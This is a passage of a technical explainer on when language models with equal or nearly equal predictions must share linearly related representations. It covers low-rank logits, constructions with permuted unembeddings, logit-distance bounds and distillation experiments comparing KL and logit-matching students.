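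However, 84,000 strings are few compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions the models made in training, and Izzo leaves open whether a larger sample would also fit a low rank. The fit also minimised cross-entropy, which gives little weight to unlikely tokens, so it doesn't show that their logits have a low rank. *Lost in Backpropagation* adds that, in theory, the limit doesn't restrict which token can be the most probable, so it needn't change the output of a model that always picks the most probable token.

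Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a much larger matrix. Each row is the beginning of a text (a "history"), and each column is a pair of a continuation (a "future") and a next token. Each entry is the centred logit of that token after the history followed by the future. They built these matrices from up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each future. In five open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, the singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α usually a little above 1/2.

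With an exponent above 1/2, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum even in an infinite matrix, so some fixed rank achieves any given accuracy. Below 1/2, the rank needed keeps growing with the matrix. OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an exponent of 0.536, while a smaller OLMo model had 0.374 before any training, so the structure comes from training. But 0.536 is only just above 1/2. At that exponent, halving the remaining squared error in a very large matrix takes about 15,000 times the rank, because the logits have a very long tail of weak directions in addition to some strong ones.

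*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), which builds on this work, defines a model as having logit rank d if no choice of histories and futures gives a matrix of rank above d. Real models have low rank only approximately. Their low-rank structure does not follow from the softmax bottleneck, which concerns one token at a time, so the exponents do not measure how well conditioned the last layer is. The exponents do show that the directions in a model's predictions differ greatly in strength. Golowich and colleagues also found that the strong directions overlapped considerably between different models. Small disagreements between models can do the most damage in the weak directions.

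The last layer is also more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Picozzi rescaled the coordinates so that the unembeddings spread equally in all directions, then measured how strongly a small change to the embedding in each direction affects the next-token distribution. In models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the effect fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank from the 2nd to the 80th most sensitive direction. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so a change in the 80th direction has to be about six times as long as one in the 2nd to have the same effect.

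Xu's preprint suggests that the directions in which the unembeddings vary least still matter. For ten open models, Xu sorted the directions of the unembedding matrix by singular value and replaced the embedding's component in the lowest 5 percent with its average. As expected, this moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average it changed the predictions several times as much. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a model may give "cup" and "glass" nearly equal probabilities. A direction that separates these two words and few others has a small singular value, because the vocabulary as a whole barely varies along it, but it determines which of the two is more probable.

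The effect is concentrated in certain contexts. The total change in prediction was larger than for random changes in only 47 to 68 percent of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. Two models with similar predictions must be fairly similar along such a direction in contexts where it distinguishes between likely tokens, but their predictions constrain it very little in other contexts.

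### What holds without the diversity condition

Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and ask what two models with equal predictions must still have in common. The models' embeddings need not be linearly related. For example, if "tea", "milk" and "coffee" have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first coordinate of an embedding adds the same amount to all three logits, and the softmax cancels it. The embeddings (5, 0.7) and (−3, 0.7) both give "tea" 0.285, "milk" 0.574 and "coffee" 0.141. A second model could therefore change the first coordinate in any way without changing the predictions. If it added a wave, for instance, no linear transformation would relate the two sets of embeddings.

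The general solution is to discard whatever can't affect a logit. Let F be the subspace that the embeddings span and G the subspace that the differences between unembeddings span. Projecting G onto F gives the active subspace of the embeddings, and projecting F onto G gives the active subspace of the unembeddings. These two subspaces always have the same dimension k, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. To compute a pivoted logit, it is enough to know the active part of the embedding and the active part of the difference vector:

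f(x)·g₀(y) = (active part of f(x)) · (active part of g₀(y)).

Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same number k of active dimensions, one invertible linear map relates the active parts of their embeddings, and a matching map relates the active parts of their unembeddings. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have equal distributions if and only if they are equivalent in this sense, so k depends only on the predictions. A model with 1,000 dimensions can be equivalent to one with 4,000 as long as both have the same k. When the models have equal dimensions and satisfy the diversity condition, every dimension is active and the result reduces to the earlier theorem.

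They then ask which linear patterns all equivalent models must share. Their main case is relational linearity. Let s be a text and q a question added after it, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the question linearly if, in the directions that distinguish the possible answers, the embedding of s followed by q is a fixed matrix times the embedding of s alone, plus a fixed vector:

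P f(s, q) = P (B f(s) + b) for every text s,

where P projects onto those directions. If the answer directions and the parts of f(s) that the equation uses both lie in active subspaces, then either every model with the same predictions has this property or none has. One consequence concerns linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's vectors. When the property holds, a linear probe on f(s) can reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if the question followed the text. This is the model's own answer, which may be wrong.

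In many models, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is nearly parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". Equal predictions guarantee that another model shares this property only within the active subspace. There, the differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a constant multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. Outside the active subspace, a model with the same predictions could have differences that aren't parallel. Yet researchers keep finding parallel differences when they plot whole vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to be diverse, or that training favours some equivalent solutions over others, but their theorem doesn't establish which explanation is right.

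The theorem handles directions that have no effect, but not directions that have very little. A direction with a singular value of one billionth still counts as active, and the proof still needs exactly equal predictions to determine it. A probe may also succeed by reading an inactive part of the embedding, in which case its success need not carry over to another model, even one with identical predictions.

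### What a finite corpus can and cannot supply

Diversity is a property of a model's vectors, and a network with random weights will normally have it before any training. Variety in the training text is something else. It determines how far the data fix a model's predictions, and hence whether two models trained on them will agree. (Theorems about latent concepts need variety of yet another kind, in the hidden variables behind the text.)

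A corpus provides good evidence of which tokens follow short, frequent contexts. If a context occurs 10,000 times, the measured frequency of a token that follows it half the time is accurate to about half a percentage point. Trained models learn many of these frequencies. Izzo compared the Pythia models' predictions with the counts in their training corpus, using a sample chosen to include strings of many lengths and frequencies. The two distributions were almost identical for 20 percent of the strings but differed widely for many others. Frequent strings with many possible continuations were surprisingly hard for the models.

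Even for frequent contexts, a corpus does not determine the logits of rare words. Suppose a word has a true probability of one in a million after a context that occurs 10,000 times. The word then has a 99 percent chance of never following that context in the corpus. If it never does, the counts are compatible with any probability from nearly zero up to about 3 in 10,000, and the top of this range is 5.7 logits above the true value. The loss hardly changes across this range, but the theorem requires two models to assign equal log-probabilities to this word too.

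Rare combinations of features are a problem even when each feature is common. If six unrelated features each occur at one position in a hundred, all six occur together at about one in a trillion, or roughly once in Chinchilla's training corpus. Izzo estimates that contexts of 20 tokens or more, which seldom recur, make up about 99 percent of a random sample of training contexts.

More text doesn't always help distinguish between models. Suppose that in a corpus every legal document is formal and every other document is informal. Let a be 1 for legal texts and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 for formal texts and 0 otherwise. Three models choose between "hereby" and one alternative, and their logits for "hereby" are 2a, 2b and a + b. On the corpus, all three give "hereby" a probability of 0.88 in legal texts and 0.50 elsewhere. For an informal legal letter, their probabilities are 0.88, 0.50 and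 0.73. If a and b are the two coordinates of a model's embeddings, the corpus contexts all lie on the line a = b and don't span the plane, although the set of all possible contexts does. The three models would remain indistinguishable however much text was added from the same source, and only a source that includes informal legal letters could separate them.

Where the corpus doesn't determine a prediction, the network's design and training procedure do. When a model receives a string with nothing before it, the only exact matches in training are the places where the string opened a training window, about one in 2,049 of its occurrences. Izzo found that the Pythia models' predictions were still closer to the counts from the whole corpus than to the counts from window openings, so the networks had applied what they learned about the string at other positions. Izzo also compared separate training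 runs, and for the larger models in that comparison, the runs' predictions were closer to each other than to the corpus counts. Some of the difference from the counts is sampling noise, but the runs also share an architecture, and a different architecture could have led to other predictions where the corpus leaves them open.

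## Why models with nearly equal predictions can have different representations

Two models can make similar predictions and still have embeddings that differ greatly along a direction in which the logits barely vary. Even if the unembeddings spread equally in all directions, a small KL divergence would not guarantee similar embeddings. The divergence weights each token by its probability, whereas the embeddings depend on the logits of all tokens, including unlikely ones.

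### One likely token and two unlikely ones

Let the vocabulary again be "tea", "milk" and "coffee", and suppose that two models make these predictions after "She put the kettle on and made a pot of":

| Token | First model | Second model | Contribution to the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0 |
| milk | 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 0.0056 |
| coffee | 0.0001 | 0.0019 | −0.0003 |

The KL divergence from the first model to the second is about 0.005 nats, but the models rank the two unlikely words in opposite order. The log-odds of "milk" against "coffee" are ln 19 (about +2.9) in the first model and about −2.9 in the second.

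Both models give "tea" the same probability, so they differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.002 between "milk" and "coffee". The first model gives "milk" 95 percent of it and the second gives "milk" 5 percent. The divergence between these two conditional distributions is large, at 2.65 nats, but it is weighted by 0.002, so the overall divergence is only 0.0053 nats. If both models made "milk" and "coffee" ten times rarer, the overall divergence would fall to 0.0005 nats, while the log-odds of "milk" against "coffee" would still be +2.9 in the first model and −2.9 in the second.

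The embeddings depend on the log-odds. Let the unembeddings of "tea", "milk" and "coffee" be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both models. The matrix L is then the identity, which is perfectly conditioned, and the coordinates of an embedding are the log-odds of "milk" and of "coffee" against "tea". The first model's embedding is (−6.26, −9.21) and the second's is (−9.21, −6.26).

For this one context, a matrix that exchanges the coordinates would relate the two models. But suppose both models give "tea" a probability of 0.998 in a thousand contexts. In half of them the first model gives "milk" a higher probability than "coffee", and which of the two words the second model ranks higher is unrelated to the first model's ranking. The models then make identical predictions in half of the contexts, and the average divergence is about 0.0027 nats, a sixtieth of the lower estimate of Chinchilla's excess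 loss. Each model has only two different embeddings for all these contexts, but contexts that share an embedding in the first model can have either embedding in the second, so no function, linear or not, could turn the first model's embeddings into the second's.

### The construction with growing norms

Nielsen and colleagues prove the general result in their 2025 paper. However small a positive number ε is, there are two models whose average KL divergence is at most ε and whose embeddings no linear transformation relates. The proof needs at least two dimensions and at least M + 1 tokens, and it constructs the models in four steps:

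1. Give all unembeddings the same length ρ. A token's logit is then ρ · c(x) · cos θ, where c(x) is the length of the context's embedding and θ is the angle between the embedding and the token's unembedding. The most likely token is the one at the smallest angle.

2. Make a second model by permuting the unembeddings, so that some tokens trade places.

3. Move the embeddings accordingly. Each context keeps the length of its embedding and the angle to its most likely token, wherever that token now is.

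4. Let ρ grow while the embeddings stay fixed.

In a small example, a model has two-dimensional representations and four tokens, "north", "east", "south" and "west", whose unembeddings point in those directions as on a map. Every embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of the context's most likely next token. A second model swaps the unembeddings of "west" and "south". In that model, the embeddings of contexts where "west" is most likely point south, those of contexts where "south" is most likely point west, and the rest are unchanged.

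No matrix can produce this change. It would have to leave the embeddings that point north and east alone, and in a plane only the identity matrix does that. But the identity matrix would leave the other embeddings alone too. (The published proof uses continuity instead. It places contexts on both sides of the boundary between two tokens, and the rearrangement moves embeddings far apart that were arbitrarily close together, which a linear map cannot do.)

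Before "west", the first model's logits are ρ for "west", 0 for "north" and "south", and −ρ for "east". The second model's logits are the same, except that the values for "north" and "east" are swapped. At ρ = 3, both models give "west" a probability of 0.907, and the KL divergence between them is 0.129 nats. At ρ = 6 the probability is 0.995 and the divergence is 0.015, and at ρ = 12 the divergence is only 0.00007. But the log-odds of "north" against "east" are ρ in the first model and −ρ in the second, so the gap between them grows from 6 to 24 as ρ rises from 3 to 12. The divergence is the same in the other three groups of contexts. The values for "north" and "east" are also swapped before "south", while those for "south" and "west" are swapped before "north" or "east".

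In general, the probability of an unlikely token falls exponentially as ρ grows, while the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for it grows at most in proportion to ρ. The token's contribution to the KL divergence is the product of the two, so it approaches zero as ρ grows.

Nielsen and colleagues use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how different the embeddings are. CCA finds a direction in each model such that the embeddings' coordinates along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible across contexts. It then finds the next most correlated pair of directions, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until it has M correlations. Their mean is 1 if the two sets of embeddings are invertible linear transformations of each other. In the four-token case, with all four groups of contexts equally common, the two correlations are 1 and 0.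 The directions with correlation 1 separate contexts that belong with "north" and "east" from those that belong with "south" and "west".

A more thorough permutation destroys the remaining agreement too. In a simulation with two-dimensional vectors, Nielsen and colleagues spaced the unembeddings evenly around a circle, permuted them together with the embeddings that belonged to them, and increased the norm:

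| Norm of the unembeddings, ρ | KL divergence (nats) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by a factor of nearly 9,000, while the canonical correlation stays near 0.001. The log-likelihood variance distance, which the same paper introduces, also barely changes, staying near 1.32. Someone who saw only the divergence in the last row would think the two models were identical.

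Such large gaps between logits are not unusual in a language model. If a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary gives one token a probability of 0.998, the others have an average probability of about 0.00000004, which corresponds to a logit about 17 below the top one.

### Near-optimal loss on text with many continuations

The theorem compares two models, but in practice researchers train each model on data and hope that a low loss will make the representations agree. Nielsen and colleagues therefore add a corollary about loss. If each input in a dataset has exactly one label, two models can both have a cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero even though no linear transformation relates their embeddings. The proof reuses the construction. With one label per input, the entropy is zero, so all of the loss is excess loss, and it approaches zero for both models as the probability of the correct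 label approaches 1.

Language doesn't meet the corollary's condition, and a model that was nearly certain of one token after every context would have a very high loss. A training corpus comes closer to meeting the condition, because most long contexts occur in it only once. But a model with almost no loss on the corpus would have memorised it and would predict new text badly.

The argument also works when a context has more than one possible continuation. Suppose that each of the four direction words can appear with or without a capital letter, which makes eight tokens, and that the context determines the word but not its capitalisation. We can add a third dimension to the vectors, with +1 in the unembedding of each capitalised token and −1 in the others. The third coordinate of an embedding then sets the odds of a capital letter, and it can vary between contexts while being the same in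 both models. Exchanging "west" and "south" works as before and leaves the divergence between the models unchanged. At ρ = 6, each model's loss is only 0.005 nats above the source's entropy, which can be as high as 0.69 nats, and the excess still vanishes as ρ grows. The corollary therefore extends to some sources with several continuations, as long as most tokens are impossible after any given context.

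Real text is at least roughly like this. According to *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), only a few tokens from the whole vocabulary recur after a particular context, and this sparsity shapes the representations that training produces. Whether the other tokens have a probability of exactly zero matters in theory. If a source gives every token some positive probability, then over a finite set of contexts a small enough excess loss forces all log-probabilities close to the source's. Two models with such a loss would be almost linearly equivalent, provided that the source itself has the form of a diverse model. (In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues prove a related bound for models whose probabilities never fall below a fixed minimum.)

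However, "small enough" is far below what models achieve, because underestimating the probability of a one-in-a-million token by a factor of 100 adds less than 0.000004 nats to the loss. So at the losses trained models reach, it matters little whether the other tokens are impossible, as in the corollary, or very improbable.

The likely tokens impose some constraints. If 20 tokens are plausible after a context and the two models agree on their probabilities, this fixes 19 differences between logits. Given both models' unembeddings, those differences provide 19 equations for an embedding with perhaps a thousand coordinates. The embedding can otherwise vary considerably, as long as the other tokens remain unlikely.

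### Rearranged clusters in image classifiers

To see whether trained networks differ in this way, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as "truck", "cat" and "ship". The classifiers differed only in the random seed. Each used a standard image network, ResNet18, to compute a two-dimensional embedding, and a smaller network to compute an unembedding for each class.

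The embeddings of each class form a cluster. Some clusters, such as "automobile" and "truck" or "cat" and "dog", are neighbours in all ten runs. Other pairs are neighbours only in some runs. "Airplane" and "bird" are neighbours in five runs, but in four others the "frog" cluster lies between them. In one pair of runs that the paper examines closely, the "truck" cluster lies between "automobile" and "ship" in one model and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The mean canonical correlation between these two models' embeddings is 0.55, although their test losses are almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18.

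The rearranged clusters look like the permutation in the proof, but the two distributions are not close in KL divergence, even though Nielsen and colleagues describe them that way. The divergence is 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, while a classifier that gives one class all the probability is only 2.3 nats from one that gives all ten classes the same probability. Even the constructed pair with the shortest unembeddings had a smaller divergence, 0.89. The test losses are also far from the near-zero values in the corollary, since a loss of 1.19 means the model gives the correct class a probability of about 30 percent in geometric mean.

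The experiment therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem, namely that two models can have the same loss and different embeddings. These two models also make different predictions, so there was no particular reason to expect their embeddings to match. In the wider set of runs, with models of two, three or five dimensions, some pairs with nearly equal losses also had quite different embeddings, while some pairs whose losses differed more had more similar ones. Equal benchmark scores are poor evidence of equal representations, even without the problem of rare tokens.

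Using so few dimensions also makes rearrangements easier to find. Clusters around a circle have an order, and changing it usually changes the geometry. In nine dimensions, ten clusters can all be equally far apart, and permuting them is then just a rotation or reflection, which CCA ignores. Language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but they have far more tokens than dimensions (about 50 to one in GPT-2), so their unembeddings can't all be equally far apart either.

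### Whether training finds such pairs

A single pair of models can disprove a guarantee, but it can't show how often the guarantee would fail. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) makes this distinction precise for models that learn to fill in hidden parts of a text. It defines the largest error that any model can have when its excess loss is within a given limit. This error shows whether exact identification holds when the limit is zero, and measures stability when the limit is above zero. A guarantee must cover every model within the limit, so one model with a large enough error disproves it.

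Cai and Shi's example of instability concerns the distribution of the text, not the representations. In a corpus of code and prose, a model may be right about each but wrong about how common they are. Once the visible part of a document reveals which kind it is, the wrong proportions hardly affect the predictions. Cai and Shi prove that the excess loss can shrink exponentially as more of the text becomes visible, while the model's overall distribution remains just as wrong. The loss depends only weakly on these proportions, as it does on the differences between representations. In Cai and Shi's case, there is a known remedy, as training sometimes with very little visible text helps.

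Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that their construction doesn't imply that training will find such models. They construct the second model in the proof by deliberately rearranging the first, and the theorem doesn't cover how gradient descent moves through the possible solutions. There are reasons to expect training to be less arbitrary than the proof allows.

Nielsen and colleagues think that "cat" and "dog" may always be neighbours in the CIFAR-10 runs because their images are so similar that placing them far apart would hurt performance, while other classes have several equally good positions. Text contains many similar ties. Because "tea" and "coffee" are both plausible in some contexts, a permutation that no longer kept their unembeddings on the same side of the embedding would raise the loss. The variety of continuations that puts language outside the corollary therefore also helps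 to fix the arrangement of the tokens, though it does so less for words that are never plausible in the same context.

A second reason is that training may favour one solution among many with almost the same loss, as *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* argues. In this analysis, the logit matrix develops a dominant low-rank part, which reflects which tokens ever follow which contexts, and a sparse part, which adjusts the frequencies of those tokens. Contexts with the same set of possible next words acquire increasingly similar embeddings, regardless of how often each word occurs. Both parts can be calculated from the data without any training. If this is right, two runs on the same data would tend towards the same geometry even where the loss alone does not determine it. Identifiability theorems could not establish this, because it would depend on how the models are trained.

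There is some experimental evidence that wider networks learn more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues drew 20,000 random points in a plane, divided the plane into slices like those of a cake, and assigned each pair of opposite slices to one class. They trained small networks to classify the points, using 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, layer widths from 16 to 256, and twenty random seeds for each combination. The representations always had two dimensions, so widening a network changed only its capacity. Among the networks with an accuracy above 90 percent, the wider ones had more similar representations, and the similarity varied less from pair to pair. Their distributions were also closer, as measured by the log-likelihood variance distance.

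The accuracy requirement excluded more narrow networks than wide ones. With six classes, 16 of the 20 narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest met it. The excluded networks had probably learned unusual solutions, so including them would most likely have strengthened the trend. But this task has plentiful data and sharp class boundaries, which a wide network can learn almost perfectly. A language model, by contrast, has to estimate the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens from very few examples, and Fehlauer and colleagues measured the most disagreement between separately trained models on such tokens.

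## Closeness measures that do bound representational difference

Nielsen and colleagues have proposed two distances between models. Unlike KL divergence, both give every token the same weight, and a small value of either guarantees similar representations. But training on text doesn't minimise either distance, and a low loss barely limits how large they can be.

### The log-likelihood variance distance

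Nielsen and colleagues (2025) work with log-odds. A token y has log-odds log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), where y₀ is a fixed pivot token. A model's embeddings depend linearly on its log-odds. If every token's log-odds in one model were a fixed multiple of its log-odds in another, plus a constant, then one model's embeddings would equal a matrix times the other's, plus a constant vector. The log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance measures how far two models' log-odds are from being related in this way.

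Let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, across contexts, of a token's log-odds in the first model, and ψ′(y) the same for the second. The main term of the distance is the standard deviation, again across contexts, of

log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y).

The term also covers the same expression with the pivot's log-probabilities in the numerators, and it takes the largest value over all tokens but one. A second term swaps the roles of tokens and contexts. Two more terms, given a tiny weight (0.00001 in the experiments), compare the values of ψ directly and ensure that the distance is zero only for equal distributions. The LLV distance is the largest of the four terms.

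To compare representations, Nielsen and colleagues take the log-odds of M tokens in each model, which are the entries of Lᵀf(x), and rescale each to a standard deviation of 1. They compute the M × M matrix of correlations between the two models' rescaled values and subtract the mean of its singular values from 1. This dissimilarity is 0 if a rotation relates the rescaled values and 1 if they are uncorrelated. They prove that if the LLV distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. The same bound holds for the unembeddings.

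The dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). With two dimensions the limit is 0.25, but the pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers with rearranged clusters had an LLV distance of about 1.55. With 1,000 dimensions the limit is 0.0005. To get below that, the two models' log-odds for every token in the set would need a correlation across contexts of at least 0.9999995. Separately trained language models are unlikely to come near this.

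Nielsen and colleagues note that the bound is loose and conjecture that a better one exists. A short argument removes the factor M. If the LLV distance is at most ε, the difference between the two models' rescaled log-odds has a standard deviation of at most 2ε, so their correlation is at least 1 − 2ε² for each token. These correlations lie on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, and the sum of a matrix's singular values is at least the sum of its diagonal. The dissimilarity is therefore at most 2ε², whatever the dimension. For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.02, compared with 200 for the published one.

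Even the sharper bound requires agreement on almost the whole vocabulary. If two tokens have log-odds that are uncorrelated between the models, the set must include at least one of them, so ε is at least 0.71 and 2ε² is at least 1. Tokens that almost never occur in the training text could easily have this effect. The guarantee also covers only the log-odds Lᵀf(x), so the embeddings themselves can still be far apart if L is badly conditioned.

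### The logit distance

In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues use a simpler distance. They centre each model's logits, so that the logits for each context add up to zero, and define

d² = the average over contexts of Σ (u(y) − u′(y))²,

where u and u′ are the two models' centred logits and the sum runs over all tokens. The logit distance is d. Statisticians who study proportions, such as the shares of minerals in a rock, know the version for a single context as the Aitchison distance.

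When two models gave "tea" a probability of 0.998 and disagreed about "milk" and "coffee", the KL divergence was only 0.005 nats, but the logit distance was 4.2. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a small logit distance. Models with a small logit distance d do make similar predictions, because the KL divergence is always at most d²/2.

Because d² is a sum over tokens, it can be large even when each difference is small. With 50,000 tokens, a difference of 0.1 in every logit gives a d² of 500. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the logits vary in the first place, and the bound on canonical correlation takes this into account:

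mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(M μ).

Here μ is the M-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits, which is the variance of the logits along the weakest direction the model uses. Replacing a model with a linearly equivalent one changes neither d nor μ, so the bound does not depend on how the vectors are scaled, unlike the singular values of the unembeddings. The same bound holds for the unembeddings.

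As an illustration with invented numbers, take a model with 1,000 dimensions and 50,000 tokens whose logits each have a standard deviation of 2 across contexts. How much d² can be, if the bound is to guarantee a mean canonical correlation of 0.9, depends on how the variance is distributed over the 1,000 directions:

| Variance of the i-th strongest direction | μ | Largest allowed d² | Typical difference per logit |
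|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all i | 200 | 20,000 | 0.63 |
| Proportional to 1/i | 26.7 | 2,670 | 0.23 |
| Proportional to 1/i² | 0.12 | 12 | 0.016 |

The requirement is demanding but conceivable in the first two cases. In the third, each logit could differ between the two models by only about a hundredth of its normal variation.

Canonical correlation has a weakness as a measure of linear equivalence. It can equal 1 for the embeddings and also for the unembeddings when the two matrices involved do not match each other, in which case the models make different predictions. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a linear dissimilarity that is zero exactly when the distributions are equal. For each choice of a pivot and M other tokens, they compute the matrix A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ from the proof of the identifiability theorem. Models with equal distributions give the same A for every choice. For other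 models, A varies with the choice, and the squared dissimilarity is the average, over all choices and contexts, of the squared distance between f(x) and A f′(x). It satisfies

linear dissimilarity ≤ √(2M/(k − 1)) · d/σ,

where k is the number of tokens and σ is the smallest singular value of L for any choice of tokens.

The first factor is small for a language model, only 0.2 with 1,000 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, but σ can also be small, which makes the bound large. The smallest singular value of a matrix is never larger than the length of its shortest column, and the columns of L are differences between unembeddings. If the two most similar tokens in the vocabulary have unembeddings 0.01 apart, then σ is at most 0.01 and the bound is at least 20 times d. A single pair of near-duplicate tokens can therefore make the bound useless, even if the models agree well everywhere else.

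### Concepts that a linear probe can read

Suppose a linear probe on the first model's embeddings gives the probabilities of each value of some concept, such as the language of a text. If the probe reproduces the concept's probabilities exactly, then some linear probe on the second model's embeddings reproduces them with an average KL divergence of at most

½ ‖A‖² d².

In this formula, A contains the coefficients that express the probe's weights as combinations of unembeddings. It is not the matrix that relates the embeddings. ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The proof uses the fact that an embedding's dot product with a combination of unembeddings is the same combination of logits, so the probe's scores can be computed from the logits alone. Applying the same combination to the second model's logits changes the scores by at most ‖A‖ times the difference between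 the two models' logits. The KL divergence between two softmax outputs is at most half the squared difference between their scores.

For example, a probe might score "French" as the logit of "le" minus the logit of "the", and "not French" as 0. Then ‖A‖² is 2 and the bound is d². If the probe instead subtracts the average logit of 100 English words from the average logit of 100 French words, ‖A‖² is 0.02 and the bound is 0.01 d². The bound is therefore tighter for concepts that affect the logits of many tokens.

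A probe that always answers 50 percent has a divergence of at most 0.69 nats from any two-valued concept. The theorem's guarantee is therefore informative only if d² is below 0.69 for the first probe, or below 69 for the second. These limits are so low because all of the models' disagreement might be on the tokens that the probe uses.

### What a small KL divergence implies about the logits

A model's loss limits its KL divergence from the source, so one would like to get from KL divergence to logit distance. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this is possible if neither model ever gives any token a probability below some minimum τ (which must be less than 1/3):

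d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)²/τ) · KL.

For a language model, the factor in front is very large. The probabilities of 50,000 tokens add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/50,000, or 0.00002. The logarithm of 0.00002 is about −10.8, its square is about 117, and four times that, divided by 0.00002, is about 23 million. For the bound to guarantee that d² is at most 1, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 nats.

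Only a model that gives every token the same probability after every context would achieve that best case. If a model ever gives one token a probability of 0.998, the remaining tokens have an average probability of about 0.00000004, so τ can be no larger than that.

| Minimum probability τ | Factor | KL needed for d² ≤ 1 | KL needed for d² ≤ 2,670 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats | 1 × 10⁻⁴ nats |
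| 0.00000004 | 29 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ nats | 9 × 10⁻⁸ nats |

Even the lower estimate of Chinchilla's excess loss, 0.16 nats, is nearly four million times the 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats in the first row. It is still over a thousand times too large under the looser limit on d² from the illustration above.

At such divergences, the KL bound hardly improves on the bound that follows from the minimum probability alone. If all probabilities are at least τ, their logarithms lie between ln τ and 0, so d² cannot exceed k(ln τ)² for a vocabulary of k tokens. The KL bound is lower than this only if the divergence is below kτ/4. This threshold is at most 0.25 nats, and it is 0.0005 nats in the second row of the table.

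A better proof could tighten the bound only slightly. Suppose the minimum probability is 0.00001, and two models give one token probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.00001, with the other tokens' probabilities scaled proportionally to compensate. The KL divergence is about 0.000004 nats, but d² is 0.48. Nielsen and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the factor 1/τ is unavoidable and that only the logarithmic part could improve. Replacing KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant, does not remove the factor.

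The losses of real language models cannot rule out dissimilar representations, but this does not show that their representations are dissimilar. Researchers who have two models with the same tokenizer can skip the KL divergence and compute the logit distance directly. It may well be large. If the logits of 40,000 rare tokens differed by about 1 between the models, d² would be around 40,000, fifteen times the limit of 2,670.

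### Distillation experiments

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The usual method minimises the KL divergence between them. Because the teacher's logits are available for every class, the student can also minimise the logit distance, and Nielsen and colleagues compared the two methods on three classification tasks:

- Synth, an artificial dataset with two-dimensional inputs, seven classes and two-dimensional representations.
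- CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes, with 50-dimensional representations and image networks of different sizes for teacher and student.
- SUB, computer-generated pictures of birds from 33 classes, with ten-dimensional representations. Each picture also has one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour, and the teachers learned to predict both class and attribute.

"KL students" minimised the KL divergence, "L2 students" the squared logit distance, and "L1 students" the sum of the absolute differences between logits, a loss that makes training more stable. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each. Concept accuracy is the accuracy of a linear probe for the bird's attribute.

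| Task | Model | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy | Linear dissimilarity to teacher | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | Teacher | 0.999 | – | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.999 | – | 49.5 | 0.58 |
| | L1 student | 0.999 | – | 1.44 | 0.999 |
| | L2 student | 0.999 | – | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher | 0.54 | – | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.48 | – | 87.6 | 0.52 |
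| | L1 student | 0.49 | – | 4.56 | 0.77 |
| | L2 student | 0.49 | – | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| SUB | Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3,100 | 0.42 |
| | L1 student | 0.92 | 0.75 | 10.0 | 0.99 |
| | L2 student | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.6 | 0.99 |

The KL students on SUB recognise bird classes slightly better than their teachers, but a probe on their embeddings identifies the attribute only 6 percent of the time, where chance is 3 percent. The students were trained without attribute labels, so they could learn about attributes only from the teacher's outputs for the 33 classes. Matching all 33 logits exactly would determine the teacher's ten-dimensional embedding, including its information about attributes. But minimising KL divergence puts little pressure on the student to match the logits of unlikely classes, and those logits presumably carried much of the attribute information.

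The L1 students still fall 17 points short of their teachers on concept accuracy, despite a mean canonical correlation of 0.99. So probe accuracy can drop substantially even when the average correlation is nearly perfect.

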